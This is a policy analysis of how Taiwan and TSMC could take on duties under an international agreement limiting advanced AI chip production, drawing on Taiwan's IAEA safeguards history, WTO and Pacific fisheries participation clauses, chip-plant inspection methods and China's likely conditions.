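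If a government treated Taiwan as a state outside the convention, a factory there could not buy thiodiglycol from Germany, even if Taiwan followed the convention's rules. If the government treated Taiwan as part of China, the sale would be legal, but China would be responsible for declaring chemical plants it does not control. The literal British reading would also allow the sale, but it would leave the plants outside the convention's inspections.

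None of these results would be acceptable in an AI agreement. MIRI's draft resembles the chemical convention, since members would normally refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Reading "State" literally would exempt Taiwan from that rule, but it would leave the main factories outside the agreement with no duties in return. Such a gap was tolerable for CFCs because Taiwan was one of many producers, but Taiwan is by far the largest producer of advanced AI chips.

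A clause like Article 4(8) would let Taiwan gain access to equipment by following the rules, and Taipei would set out its obligations in a declaration. The clause would need to apply to "any State or customs territory", and someone would have to judge whether Taiwan was complying. If China could veto that judgment, Taiwan might comply fully and still be treated as an outsider.

### An outline declaration

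A useful declaration would have to be much more specific than Taiwan's climate pledge. The time limits in this outline are illustrative:

1. **Statute.** The declaration takes effect only after parliament has passed an act to carry it out. The act covers exports to every destination, chips that stay in Taiwan, and total production.
2. **Duties on companies.** TSMC and any other company in Taiwan that makes or packages accelerators above the agreed performance threshold must stay within its production limit. It must record wafers, working dies and finished accelerators for each order. Fines rise with the value of the chips.
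3. **Data.** Companies report each month to the economics ministry, which passes the figures to the agreement's technical body within 30 days. If the body cannot accept them from Taipei, the ministry sends them to any party that asks. The act permits this disclosure and restricts how foreign governments may use it.
4. **Outside review.** A panel examines the figures every year and publishes its findings. Participating governments nominate most of its members. If the panel finds a breach and the ministry does not correct it within 60 days, the ministry stops issuing export permits for accelerators until it does.
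5. **Withdrawal.** Taiwan gives 12 months' written notice. Production limits, reporting and review continue until the notice expires.
6. **Supply.** Taiwan may suspend its duties if the parties cut off chipmaking equipment to companies that are complying.

The fourth point corrects two weaknesses of the human-rights reviews. Taipei invited those experts itself, so other governments have less reason to trust their independence, and there is no automatic consequence when Taipei rejects their advice. A yearly panel could also examine many more figures than experts who visit every four or five years, though someone would still have to check the factories.

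Without the notice period, even a modest plant could make the processors for hundreds of thousands of extra accelerators within a month of Taiwan's withdrawal.

The supply clause is there because Taiwan cannot give itself rights by declaration. The Guiding Principles say that a unilateral declaration cannot impose obligations on other states without their consent, so Taipei could not oblige the Netherlands to keep licensing exports of ASML's machines. It could only make its own promise conditional on continued supply.

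Taiwan's constitution gives the president the power to conclude treaties. In 1993, its highest judicial body ruled that parliament must consider international agreements on important matters or on people's rights and duties. A unilateral declaration is not an agreement, but this one would limit the business of Taiwan's largest company. Getting parliament to approve the declaration's text as well as the act would make it harder for a later government to claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

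### Elections, deadlock and Beijing

The covenants give some reason to think that a declaration could survive a change of government. The Kuomintang opposed human-rights bills while out of power, according to the Taipei Times commentary, but passed the implementation act after returning to office. The reviews continued when the Democratic Progressive Party took over in 2016. But neither party had much to gain by ending the reviews, while a new government after the January 2028 elections might see a great deal to gain from letting TSMC sell more accelerators.

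A new parliament could also repeal the act by an ordinary majority. The cabinet can ask parliament to reconsider a bill, but has to accept it if more than half of all members insist. Taiwan's international promise would still run for 12 months, and other governments could accuse Taiwan of a breach, but TSMC would no longer have a duty under Taiwanese law to follow the limits. During those months, the limits would depend on foreign pressure, mainly from the United States.

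Legislative deadlock could stop the declaration from taking effect. Taiwan's cabinet sent a climate bill to parliament in 2006, but parliament did not pass it until June 2015, largely because industry did not support it, according to Cheng. An act limiting accelerator production would face a more powerful opponent if TSMC resisted it. The president could make a declaration before parliament voted, but this might bind Taiwan internationally to limits that no Taiwanese official could enforce. It would be safer to announce a plan, use the ministry's existing permit powers in the meantime, and describe Taiwan as "legally bound" only once the act took effect.

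Deadlock after the act had passed could also leave a performance threshold written into the act out of date, since accelerators change every year or two. Parliament could avoid repeated votes by letting the ministry update the technical thresholds by public notice, while still voting on any change to the production limit.

China would almost certainly object. It could not legally block the declaration, which needs no one's acceptance, but it could press other governments to ignore it and the technical body to refuse Taiwan's data. The Copenhagen meeting shows the risk of publicity, because a public statement from Taiwan ended negotiations that might have solved its problem quietly. But a unilateral declaration must be public to be legally binding, so Taiwan could not avoid offending Beijing by keeping its promise secret.

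Taiwan might manage both by publishing the declaration at home and sending it to each government through its representative offices, without asking a conference of the parties to discuss it. The text could use the name under which Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization and make no claim about statehood. If China still stopped the technical body from accepting TSMC's figures, Japan and the United States could get them directly from Taipei. China would have to ask Taipei for the figures or rely on what other governments chose to pass on, so it has a reason to let the technical body receive them.

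## Nuclear inspections in Taiwan and inspection of chip plants

A declaration from Taipei would be more credible if foreign inspectors could check it inside TSMC's plants. Taiwan has long experience of foreign inspections, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has kept inspecting its nuclear sites since Taipei lost its place in the Agency in 1971. The IAEA uses inspections and accounting, which it calls safeguards, to check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

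### How the inspections outlasted Taiwan's membership

American officials made the first inspections under a 1955 agreement on nuclear cooperation. In 1964 the two governments passed the job to the IAEA, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA* (2025), a web page by Taiwan's nuclear regulator. The inspections now rest on two later agreements, known by their IAEA document numbers:

- **INFCIRC/133**, in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969), covers a research reactor that Taiwan was buying from Canada.
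- **INFCIRC/158**, in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), has the United States as a third party and covers American nuclear supplies and what Taiwan makes with them.

The IAEA's Board approved the three-party agreement in February 1971, while Taipei still held China's UN seat. The parties signed it on 6 December, six weeks after Resolution 2758. The text the Agency published the following March still used the name "Republic of China."

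Taipei had ratified the nuclear non-proliferation treaty (NPT) in 1970. Other parties without nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under safeguards, but Taiwan never concluded the standard agreement for doing so. The 1971 agreement does not mention the NPT, although NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, describes it as containing a promise to keep following the treaty. That promise comes from Taipei's own statements, and the United States regards Taiwan as bound by the NPT, according to a 2014 message to Congress in the White House's *Taiwan 123 Agreement*. When Beijing joined the treaty in 1992, it declared Taipei's signature and ratification void. The inspectors can work despite this dispute because their rights come from the two agreements.

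The Agency avoids taking a position on Taiwan's legal status in its reports. It counts the states where it applies safeguards and adds the footnote "And Taiwan, China." In another note, it states that the names and numbers in the report imply no opinion on any territory's legal status. Both notes appear in IAEA (2024) and in the IAEA's report to its 69th General Conference.

In 1998 Taiwan also accepted the measures in the Additional Protocol, which give inspectors more information and access to more places so they can look for undeclared nuclear work. Taiwan's regulator did this by exchanging letters with the IAEA, rather than signing a protocol as other governments do. Inspectors make routine and unannounced visits. Since 1995, Taiwan has also kept a nuclear expert at its office in Austria, where the IAEA is based.

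### Who owes what in the three-party agreement

INFCIRC/158 works through a list of nuclear material, equipment and buildings:

1. **Notification.** The United States and Taiwan jointly tell the Agency about each transfer to Taiwan, normally within two weeks of arrival. They give the quantity, composition, sender and recipient.
2. **Listing.** The Agency has 30 days to add the item to the list or explain that it cannot inspect it.
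3. **Products.** Plutonium made in a listed reactor counts as listed from the moment of production. A building also goes on the list while it contains listed equipment or material.
4. **Use.** Taiwan promises the other two parties not to use anything on its list for a military purpose. The United States makes the same promise about nuclear material it receives back from Taiwan.
5. **Inspection.** The Agency inspects the listed items, and Taiwan must cooperate and give its inspectors legal immunities. The United States suspends its own inspection rights over those items.
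6. **Breach.** The Agency's Board calls on the government at fault to put things right. If it does not, the Board can use the penalties in the Agency's statute, which include recalling material and reporting to the UN Security Council.
7. **Fallback.** If the Agency can no longer do its job, the items come off the list and the American inspection rights revive. The Agency may give Washington the information it needs to use them.
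8. **Exit.** Any party can leave on six months' notice, but the agreement continues to cover plutonium already made in Taiwan until the Agency releases it.

An arbitration panel settles disputes, and its decisions bind all three parties. Taiwan can demand arbitration on the same terms as the other two, which it could not do under the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. Only the three parties can bring claims, so another government, such as Japan's, could only raise a problem with the Agency or with Washington.

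The Taiwan Relations Act kept the agreement in force under American law after 1979. The 2014 nuclear agreement between AIT and TECRO relies on that, and notes that the IAEA still applies safeguards in Taiwan. It also prohibits plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel on the island. In return, the American side must "endeavor" to ensure a reliable supply of reactor fuel. TSMC would want a similar commitment on the supply of chipmaking equipment.

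### What Beijing has tolerated

The People's Republic joined the IAEA only in 1984, after the Agency had been inspecting Taiwan for two decades. Beijing has disputed Taipei's place in the NPT but has let the inspections continue. They help prevent Taiwan from building a nuclear bomb, and the name "Taiwan, China" fits Beijing's description of the island.

China has even cooperated to some extent. The White House message mentions that Taiwan's authorities have established relationships with mainland officials on nuclear safety. American and Chinese officials also shared limited information about Taiwan's nuclear work at meetings called "Opera Organizations", according to *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a book summary from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group.

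Beijing might accept chip inspectors for similar reasons, since the inspectors could show whether American companies were taking more accelerators than agreed. But Beijing would have to approve a new arrangement, whereas it inherited the nuclear one.

### The secret weapons programme

For about two decades, Taiwan worked towards nuclear weapons while inspectors visited its reactors. The Canadian research reactor was central to the plan. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, which can be used in a bomb after a chemical process called reprocessing separates it from the fuel. American intelligence estimated in 1972 that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, according to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007), a collection of declassified American records.

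In mid-1976 the IAEA's head of safeguards, Rudolf Rometsch, inspected the reactor and nearby laboratories. His findings raised suspicions of secret reprocessing work. The United States protested, and in September Taiwan promised to stop all activities related to reprocessing. Within months American diplomats learned that Taiwan's nuclear institute was in contact with a Dutch company about reprocessing technology.

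In early 1977, an inspector discovered an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that the safeguards did not cover. Someone could have removed used fuel through it without the Agency noticing. Inspectors had found no fuel missing, and they blamed a lack of Taiwanese cooperation more than a fault in the safeguards. The Agency then installed more cameras, examined the used fuel and took steps to inspect all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities, as the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) recounts.

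The Carter administration demanded much more than the Agency could. It told Taiwan to suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium, end work on weapons-usable materials and put every present and future nuclear facility under the American cooperation agreement. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted these demands in April. The reactor's closure was described as "routine maintenance", and only a few people at the institute knew that this was untrue.

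American teams kept returning, and in 1978 they found signs of secret uranium enrichment at a military research institute whose director had not wanted them to visit. Chiang complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

The work resumed in the 1980s. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to develop the ability to build weapons within three to six months, the longest the military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack. Taiwan also began building a fairly large secret plant to separate plutonium.

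The main source this time was an informant, Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director. The CIA took him and his family to the United States in January 1988, ABC17 News reports. Chiang, by then president, died the same month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme. An American team visited the institute and found a shielded laboratory for handling radioactive material. By late March Taiwan had shut the reactor and stopped building the secret plant, according to a New York Times report summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Workers later filled the plant with concrete to make it unusable, which took 50 trucks and most of the island's daily concrete output.

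### Inspection or dependence on Washington?

Inspectors did much to expose the work of the 1970s. They had less success in the 1980s, when Taiwan did its most sensitive work in an undeclared plant. Safeguards still made the programme slower and riskier, because Taiwan could not openly separate plutonium from fuel that the Agency was counting.

American pressure ended the work both times. Taiwan depended on the United States for reactor fuel and defence, so it could not risk a break with Washington. The IAEA could report a violation, but it had nothing comparable to withhold. Without American pressure, Taiwan might well have responded to the discoveries of 1977 by making another promise and hiding its laboratory better.

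Washington also handled the matter quietly, without challenging Taiwan's programme in international forums, as The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) points out. That worked because the United States had its own strong reasons to stop a Taiwanese bomb. An AI agreement could not rely on the same incentive. If TSMC made more accelerators than the agreement allowed, American companies would probably be the buyers, and Washington might prefer to ignore it. The inspectors would therefore need to report to every party at the same time.

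### A three-party agreement for chips

An AI agreement could follow INFCIRC/158 fairly closely, with its own technical body in the Agency's place, and AIT and TECRO signing for the two governments. The parties would list the American equipment in TSMC's plants. Under the nuclear rules for buildings and products, the plants and every accelerator die made in them would then be added to the list. The United States already claims authority over chips on much the same basis under the foreign direct product rule, but here Taiwan would have agreed to the inspections.

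Other suppliers could take part too. INFCIRC/133 allowed the supplying country to report shipments for the reactor, which gave the IAEA a second set of records. The Dutch government could likewise report shipments of ASML's lithography machines. In 1980 West Germany considered adding its nuclear exports to the three-party list. American officials replied that Washington and Taipei would both have to approve each addition, and that the three governments would need to settle who would inspect if the IAEA could not. The Netherlands would face the same questions over ASML's machines.

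### What inspectors would count

MIRI's draft leaves its methods for monitoring chip production to an unwritten annex. TSMC's ordinary production records could supply much of what is missing. A modern plant uses software to track every batch of wafers so that engineers can find faults and the company can bill its customers.

| Stage | What to count | Existing record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
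| Masks | Sets of masks for each design | Mask stock and usage logs | How many dies work |
| Wafer starts | Wafers that enter production for each design | Production software | How many dies work |
| Testing | Working dies on each wafer | Test results | Where the dies go |
| Packaging | Dies and memory stacks used, finished accelerators | Packaging and scrap records | The final user |
| Shipment | Accelerators sent to each customer | Invoices and customs papers | Later resale |

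Masks are the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print a chip's layers. Each chip design needs its own set of dozens of masks, so TSMC would need an undeclared set to make an undeclared accelerator. Inspectors could photograph new sets, seal those not in use and compare mask usage logs with the lithography machines' exposure counts. Each die as large as the H100's needs its own exposure for each layer. At the 63 dies per wafer worked out earlier, 20,000 wafers would need at least 1.26 million exposures per layer. Inspectors would ask TSMC to explain a machine log that showed 1.5 million.

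Nuclear inspectors compare what enters a plant with what leaves it and what remains. The same sum works for dies:

unaccounted dies = opening stock + working dies made − dies shipped in accelerators − dies destroyed − closing stock

Suppose a quarter begins with 100,000 working dies in stock, and TSMC makes another million. It ships 950,000 accelerators with one die each, destroys 20,000 dies damaged in packaging and ends with 120,000 in stock. That leaves 10,000 dies unaccounted for. This is 1% of production, but 625 times the number of H100s that MIRI's draft would allow in one place without monitoring. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's Blackwell models, combine two large dies, so inspectors would have to count two dies for each of these accelerators shipped.

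Dies are easier to count than plutonium, which can be dissolved in acid or stuck in pipes and can only be measured with some error. Test software records the result for each die by its position on a numbered wafer. Rejected dies are the weak point, because a die that fails at full speed may still work with part of its circuitry switched off. Inspectors should therefore watch the destruction of rejected dies or check samples of them.

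Inspectors could check a random sample of wafers instead of every one. Plants usually move wafers in batches of up to 25, so an order of 20,000 wafers would fill 800 batches. Suppose TSMC had labelled 16 of them as phone chips when they held accelerators. At 50 working dies per wafer, those batches would contain 20,000 accelerator dies. If inspectors opened 100 batches at random, the chance of missing all 16 would be roughly (700/800)¹⁶, or 12%, so they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Opening 150 would raise that to about 96%. Inspectors could easily tell a phone chip from a large accelerator by looking at the die size and layout under a microscope.

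The sample would have to include batches labelled as phone chips. Inspectors who checked only declared accelerators could miss this kind of diversion, much as the IAEA had trouble with laboratories that Taiwan did not declare.

Building a secret plant would be much harder for TSMC than it was for Taiwan's nuclear institute. Leading-edge production needs large, expensive buildings, a lot of electricity and machines from a few suppliers. Inspectors could compare ASML's deliveries with the machines they found. Finished chips are the greater worry, because a small vehicle could carry thousands of dies.

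### Protecting TSMC's secrets

Inspectors would see information that TSMC's rivals would pay a great deal for. The share of working dies on each wafer, for example, shows how well a new process is going and affects the prices customers will accept. Inspectors need this figure for the sum above, but not TSMC's process recipes or Nvidia's design files. Die size, transistor count, number of memory stacks and quantities would be enough for most checks.

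TSMC could let inspectors read detailed records only on computers inside the plant and bar them from making copies. The technical body would receive totals and a note of any discrepancy. The records could list customers by code name. Taiwan's economics ministry would hold the key and release a name only during an investigation of a suspected breach.

Cryptography would help to stop TSMC from altering the records between visits:

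1. Each day TSMC's software turns every batch record, with a random number added, into a short string called a hash. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents.
2. TSMC combines these into a single hash for the day and sends it to the technical body, which learns nothing about the batches from it.
3. Months later, inspectors choose some batches at random and ask to see their records.
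4. They recalculate the hashes. If TSMC has changed a record since the day it was made, the result will not match.

A valid hash proves only that a record has not changed. A record that was false from the first day would also have a valid hash, so inspectors must still compare records with actual wafers.

The inspectors' nationality would also be sensitive. Governments can refuse particular IAEA inspectors, and Taipei would almost certainly refuse Chinese officials in TSMC's plants. Beijing would not trust a team of Americans. Inspectors from countries without a major chip industry would be a reasonable compromise, provided they were trained by engineers with factory experience and barred from working for a chipmaker for some years afterwards.

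### Where the nuclear model falls short

A nuclear reactor can run for decades with few changes to its basic design. TSMC introduces a major process every two or three years, and its customers release new accelerators even more often. If the technical body took 30 days to list each new design, as the IAEA may for nuclear items, it could delay production across the industry. A better rule would let TSMC start work once it had declared a design, and have inspectors check the declaration before the first shipment. Wafers spend a month or more in the plant, which would give inspectors time to do this.

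Commercial secrecy is also a bigger problem at chip plants than it was at Taiwan's reactors. TSMC competes for customers with Samsung and Intel, whose home governments would probably be parties to the AI agreement, whereas Taiwan's power company did not compete with foreign reactor operators. TSMC could lose orders because of a leak even if it had obeyed every limit.

The IAEA itself is the hardest part of the nuclear arrangement to reproduce for chip plants. Its statute already allowed it to inspect nuclear activities at a government's request, so its Board needed only to approve the request. No international agency has a similar mandate for chip plants, and under MIRI's draft, China could veto an arrangement with Taipei before inspections began.

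Taiwan's nuclear case suggests a way to reduce that risk. The United States inspected first, and the IAEA took over later. An AIT–TECRO agreement could likewise let American inspectors into TSMC's plants before the AI agreement was ready, and include a clause transferring the work to the technical body once it existed. If China vetoed the transfer, the Americans could carry on, but China would then have to rely on the United States' count of the accelerators American companies were getting.

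## Treaty clauses that could count Taiwan, and China's conditions

American inspectors could enter TSMC's plants under an agreement between AIT and TECRO, but Taiwan would still be outside the AI agreement. Drafters could instead let Taiwan join under a description other than "state", as two treaties that China has also joined already do. The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits "separate customs territories", and a Pacific fisheries convention admits "fishing entities". China set conditions for accepting both arrangements, and it may ask for more now.

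### The separate customs territory

Article XII of the agreement that created the WTO opens membership to "any State or separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its foreign trade and the other matters the agreement covers. A customs territory is an area with its own tariffs and trade rules. Taiwan meets this test because its government controls its own trade. In *Taiwan's WTO Membership and Its International Implications*, Charnovitz (2006) credits the wording of Article XII with allowing Taiwan to become a full member alongside China.

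The idea came from the WTO's predecessor, the GATT. Taiwan applied to join on 1 January 1990 as the "Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", a list of the main islands it governs. Beijing replied that Taiwan had no right to apply on its own. *GATT Membership for Taiwan* (Qin 1992) explains that China wanted members to consider Taiwan only after China had regained its own place, and then only with Beijing's approval.

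In September 1992 the chairman of the GATT's council announced a compromise under which members would not approve Taiwan's terms before China's. Taiwan would go by "Chinese Taipei" for short, and its officials' titles would have no bearing on sovereignty. China won the order of entry and the name, but not the power to approve Taiwan's membership.

Taiwan's entry to the WTO was delayed by several years because China had to join first. Taiwan settled its terms with the United States in 1998, but China's negotiations lasted until 2001. Ministers approved China's membership on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's the next day. If an AI agreement copied this rule, China could delay the limits on TSMC for as long as it chose to negotiate.

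Taiwan has the same vote as any other WTO member and can bring cases. In 2010, Taiwan, the United States and Japan won a case against the European Union over tariffs on electronics. Charnovitz points out that Taiwan could also bring a case against China, although their joint membership is not a bilateral treaty. Taiwan does not appear to have ever formally done so, even after China banned its pineapples in 2021.

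Taiwan also accepted the same kind of duties as other WTO members. In the report on its accession, Taiwan's representative promised to implement the agreement fully from the day it joined. He added that treaties have the force of domestic law in Taiwan once it has ratified and promulgated them. Taiwan could join an AI agreement the same way, though its parliament would still have to create the penalties.

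A clause admitting customs territories has two drawbacks for an AI agreement. First, it would also admit Hong Kong and Macau, which are WTO members in their own right, and so might give Beijing three votes. Drafters could prevent this by admitting only customs territories that make leading-edge chips. Second, if the agreement took its definitions or testing methods from a UN agency, Taiwan would have to follow rules it had no part in writing. Charnovitz sees the same danger in the WTO, because Taiwan is a member but is excluded from many bodies that set international standards.

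Article XIII of the WTO's founding agreement also lets an existing member refuse to apply the WTO agreements to a new one, if it gives notice before the other members approve the newcomer's terms. Neither China nor Taiwan used this against the other. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let Beijing deny that it had any treaty relationship with Taipei, while Taiwan's duties to Japan, the United States and the other members remained in force.

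### The fishing entity

Taiwan has one of the world's largest tuna fleets, and a fisheries agreement without Taiwan would have left that fleet uncovered, much as an AI agreement without Taiwan would leave out TSMC. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement therefore applies its rules, with the necessary changes, to "other fishing entities" with vessels on the high seas. It doesn't define the term, which was widely understood to mean Taiwan.

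The Western and Central Pacific fisheries convention of 2000 developed the idea further. Article 9 lets a fishing entity take part in the commission that manages the region's tuna, "including decision-making", once it has agreed to follow the convention's rules. Annex I sets out the procedure:

- The entity delivers a written instrument to the depositary, which is New Zealand's government. The instrument takes effect after 30 days.
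- It must comply with the convention's obligations, and it can withdraw on one year's notice.
- Any party to a dispute involving the entity can send the dispute to binding arbitration if talks fail.
- These provisions are "solely for the purposes of this Convention".

Taiwan joined the commission in late 2004 as Chinese Taipei. It votes, pays a share of the budget and has to control its own vessels. Taiwan is bound by a document it signed, which gives the other members a stronger commitment than unilateral adherence would. The depositary received the document without having to decide whether Taiwan is a state.

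China got several things it wanted from this text. Taiwan is not a "contracting party" and does not use its official name. The last clause also makes it hard to cite the convention as a precedent elsewhere. Taiwan's disputes go to arbitration under a separate provision, while contracting parties use the procedures in the Fish Stocks Agreement. China did not get a veto over Taiwan's participation. It abstained when the conference adopted the convention, but joined in 2004.

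| | WTO | Pacific fisheries convention |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Taiwan | Separate customs territory | Fishing entity |
| Is Taiwan a full party? | Yes | No, but it agrees in writing to follow the rules |
| Vote | Same as other members | Yes |
| Disputes | Same system as other members | Arbitration under a special provision |
| What China obtained | Earlier entry, the name, a disclaimer on sovereignty | A lesser legal status for Taiwan, the name, a clause limiting the precedent |

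An AI agreement could borrow the fisheries wording almost unchanged by replacing "fishing entity" with "chip-producing entity", but it would need to change the rules on entry into force. A fishing entity can join only after the convention has entered into force, and only states count towards bringing it into force. This caused no problem for the tuna convention because enough states were ready to ratify. An AI agreement could stall if its entry into force depended on the most important producer, which could not join until then.

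### Why China may want more now

Beijing made these bargains while it was trying to join the same organisations or soon after it had joined, and it was careful not to set a general rule. When APEC, a forum for economic cooperation around the Pacific, admitted China, Taiwan and Hong Kong together in 1991, Chinese delegates told reporters that the arrangement would not apply to other international bodies, according to Qin.

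Qin also describes two less generous arrangements. In 1986 the Asian Development Bank admitted China and renamed Taiwan, a founding member, "Taipei, China" against its wishes. Taiwan kept its membership but boycotted the annual meetings for two years. In Interpol, the international police organisation, Taiwan could take part only within the Chinese delegation and without a vote. This model would be nearly useless for an agreement on chips, because Beijing would speak for factories it does not control.

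The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, is also open to separate customs territories. China and Taiwan applied within a week of each other in September 2021. Beijing objected to Taiwan's application, though it had no vote because it wasn't a member. By the end of 2025 the members had admitted Britain but had not started accession talks with either China or Taiwan. Suitable wording makes it legally possible for Taiwan to join a treaty, but other governments must still be willing to go against China's wishes.

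### Taiwan at the APEC meetings in Shenzhen

China's year as APEC host in 2026 gives the best recent evidence of how it treats Taiwan in a body that both belong to. The dispute began in November 2025, when Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, accused China of adding conditions after promising in writing to support Taiwan's "equal participation" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *China's harder stance toward Taiwan may impact 'equal participation'*, 2025). China's foreign ministry denied that there was a safety problem. It told Reuters that the key to Taiwan's attendance was compliance with the "one China" principle and an APEC memorandum (Huang, *Taiwan blasts Beijing over APEC posturing*, 2025). Taipei says it attends as a member and has never accepted that principle as a condition.

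China did not apply its conditions consistently. Labour Minister Hung Sun-han went to China for an APEC meeting in September 2026, the first minister from President Lai's government to do so. He said that China had treated him like any other delegate, and that he had entered on the meeting's invitation letter, without the permit China issues to Taiwanese visitors (The Straits Times' *Taiwan minister says he was not 'belittled' on rare trip to China*).

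The same month, China blocked Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin from a meeting on small businesses in Guangzhou, citing political reasons, a Taiwanese official said after the leaders' summit (Fakti, *Taiwan reports cases of improper treatment by China during APEC meetings*). This is the most worrying detail for an AI agreement because Kung's ministry issues Taiwan's chip export permits, so he or his staff would be the natural delegates to any meeting about limits on TSMC.

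The two sides also argued about the invitation to the leaders' summit. Taipei wanted a Chinese official to deliver it in person, as in 2014, but China emailed it. On 11 November Taipei named Stan Shih, founder of the computer maker Acer, as its envoy and again asked for a written guarantee of equal treatment. Beijing answered that "Chinese Taipei may attend meetings" if it followed established practices, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan appoints Acer founder as APEC envoy* (2026).

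Shih did attend the summit on 18 and 19 November, and over the year more than 400 Taiwanese delegates from over 25 ministries and agencies travelled to meetings in China. This went better than in 2001, when Taiwan boycotted the Shanghai summit after a quarrel over whom it could send. But Taiwan's participation took 17 rounds of talks with Beijing and pressure from friendly governments, even though the forum makes no binding rules.

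An AI agreement would need more specific wording than "equal participation", which Taipei and Beijing read differently. It could let every participant choose its own delegates, and require any host to admit them all or lose the right to host the meeting. It could also let delegates vote by video. Otherwise, a host could delay a decision on TSMC without casting a vote, by refusing to admit experts from Taiwan's economics ministry.

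### What Beijing and Washington have said about AI

The US and China have so far avoided both Taiwan and chips in their dialogue on AI, at least in public. They held the first session in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. China's foreign ministry published an eight-point consensus from the visit. As reported in Business Standard's *China, US agree to $30 billion tariff cut, AI dialogue* (2026), it covered tariffs, AI, Iran and the hosting of summits, but not chips or Taiwan.

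The American description of the agenda is similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He did not mention production limits in the remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination so that AI "always remains under human control". According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi raised Taiwan separately, telling the United States to "do the right thing", and Trump said he did not support Taiwan's independence. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes. The next day Trump announced that the two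 leaders would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when talks would begin.

Chips are one of the sharpest disputes between the two governments, and leaving them out made the other announcements easier, so this silence does not imply that China consents to an arrangement with Taipei. It does mean that neither side has publicly committed to a position on TSMC that it would later have to abandon.

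China's wider statements on AI are less promising for Taiwan. On 28 September its foreign ministry said that it valued the UN's central role in governing AI, Xinhua reported. Taiwan's legal position is weakest at the UN because of the Secretariat's reading of Resolution 2758. China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, called in October for talks on "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump told APEC leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A bilateral agreement between China and the United States would have no participation clause for Taiwan to use, and Taiwan's duties would have to come through Washington.

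No Chinese official appears to have said what Beijing would demand if an AI agreement did cover TSMC. Its past conduct suggests five conditions, and they would not all do the same damage:

| Likely condition | Where it comes from | Effect on an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan uses a name such as "Chinese Taipei" | WTO, APEC, fisheries | Little practical effect |
| The text denies any effect on sovereignty or other treaties | WTO, fisheries | Little practical effect |
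| China joins first | WTO | China could delay the limits on TSMC |
| China influences who represents Taiwan | APEC in 2001 and 2026 | The officials who control chip permits might be absent |
| Beijing approves Taiwan's participation | Its GATT demand, and its present policy on the World Health Assembly | Beijing could veto inspections or withdraw its approval later |

Taiwan has tolerated the first two conditions for decades. Negotiators could soften the third by letting Taiwan join on the day the agreement enters into force, whether or not China's talks on other subjects have finished. The last two would give Beijing some control over TSMC, which Taipei is determined to prevent, so an agreement that accepted them would probably lose Taiwan's cooperation.

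### Duties without a vote

Taipei has its own reasons to be wary. Scholars warned after the Shenzhen summit that diplomacy between the major powers could leave Taiwan out of decisions that affect it, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026). Taiwan has already faced sanctions over rhinoceros horn under a treaty in which it had no vote.

High-performance computing brought TSMC about $31.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 68% of its $46.7 billion revenue. A production limit that cut this business by 10% would cost the company about $3.2 billion a quarter. MIRI's draft would at first leave the limit to the United States, which buys many of TSMC's accelerators, and China, which claims Taiwan.

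Other members would be just as unhappy if votes depended on output, because Taiwan would outvote everyone. The fisheries commission has a more workable system. It allocates the permitted catch by consensus, so Taiwan can block an allocation it considers unfair. Other important decisions can go to a vote if consensus fails. Members then vote in two groups, one made up of Pacific island countries and their partners and the other of everyone else. A proposal needs three-quarters of the votes in each group, but two votes against are never enough to defeat it.

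In an AI agreement, the two groups could be chip producers and other members. Taiwan would need the support of two other producers, perhaps South Korea and Japan, to defeat a proposal. Setting Taiwan's production limit could require consensus, as setting a share of the catch does. The other members would have to accept that Taiwan could block a new limit, but an existing limit would stay in place until the members agreed on a replacement.

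### Three ways for the agreement to start

Even if the participation clause admits Taiwan, the agreement still needs an entry-into-force clause, which sets out whose acceptance is needed before the agreement binds anyone. A poorly drafted one could prevent the agreement from ever taking effect.

In this hypothetical example, Taiwan makes 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, the United States 5%, South Korea 4% and China 1%. Taiwan's share is a round figure close to the common estimate of TSMC's share of AI processors, and the other three are illustrative. The example also assumes that the UN Secretary-General is the depositary and refuses a ratification from Taipei.

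| The agreement starts when | Most that can happen without Taiwan's ratification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, China, South Korea and Taiwan have all ratified | Three of the four ratify | It never starts |
| Ratifying parties make 50% of leading-edge chips | 5% + 4% + 1% = 10% | It stalls at 10% |
| Plants making 90% of leading-edge chips have certified controls | Inspectors certify plants in Taiwan and elsewhere, up to 100% | It can start |

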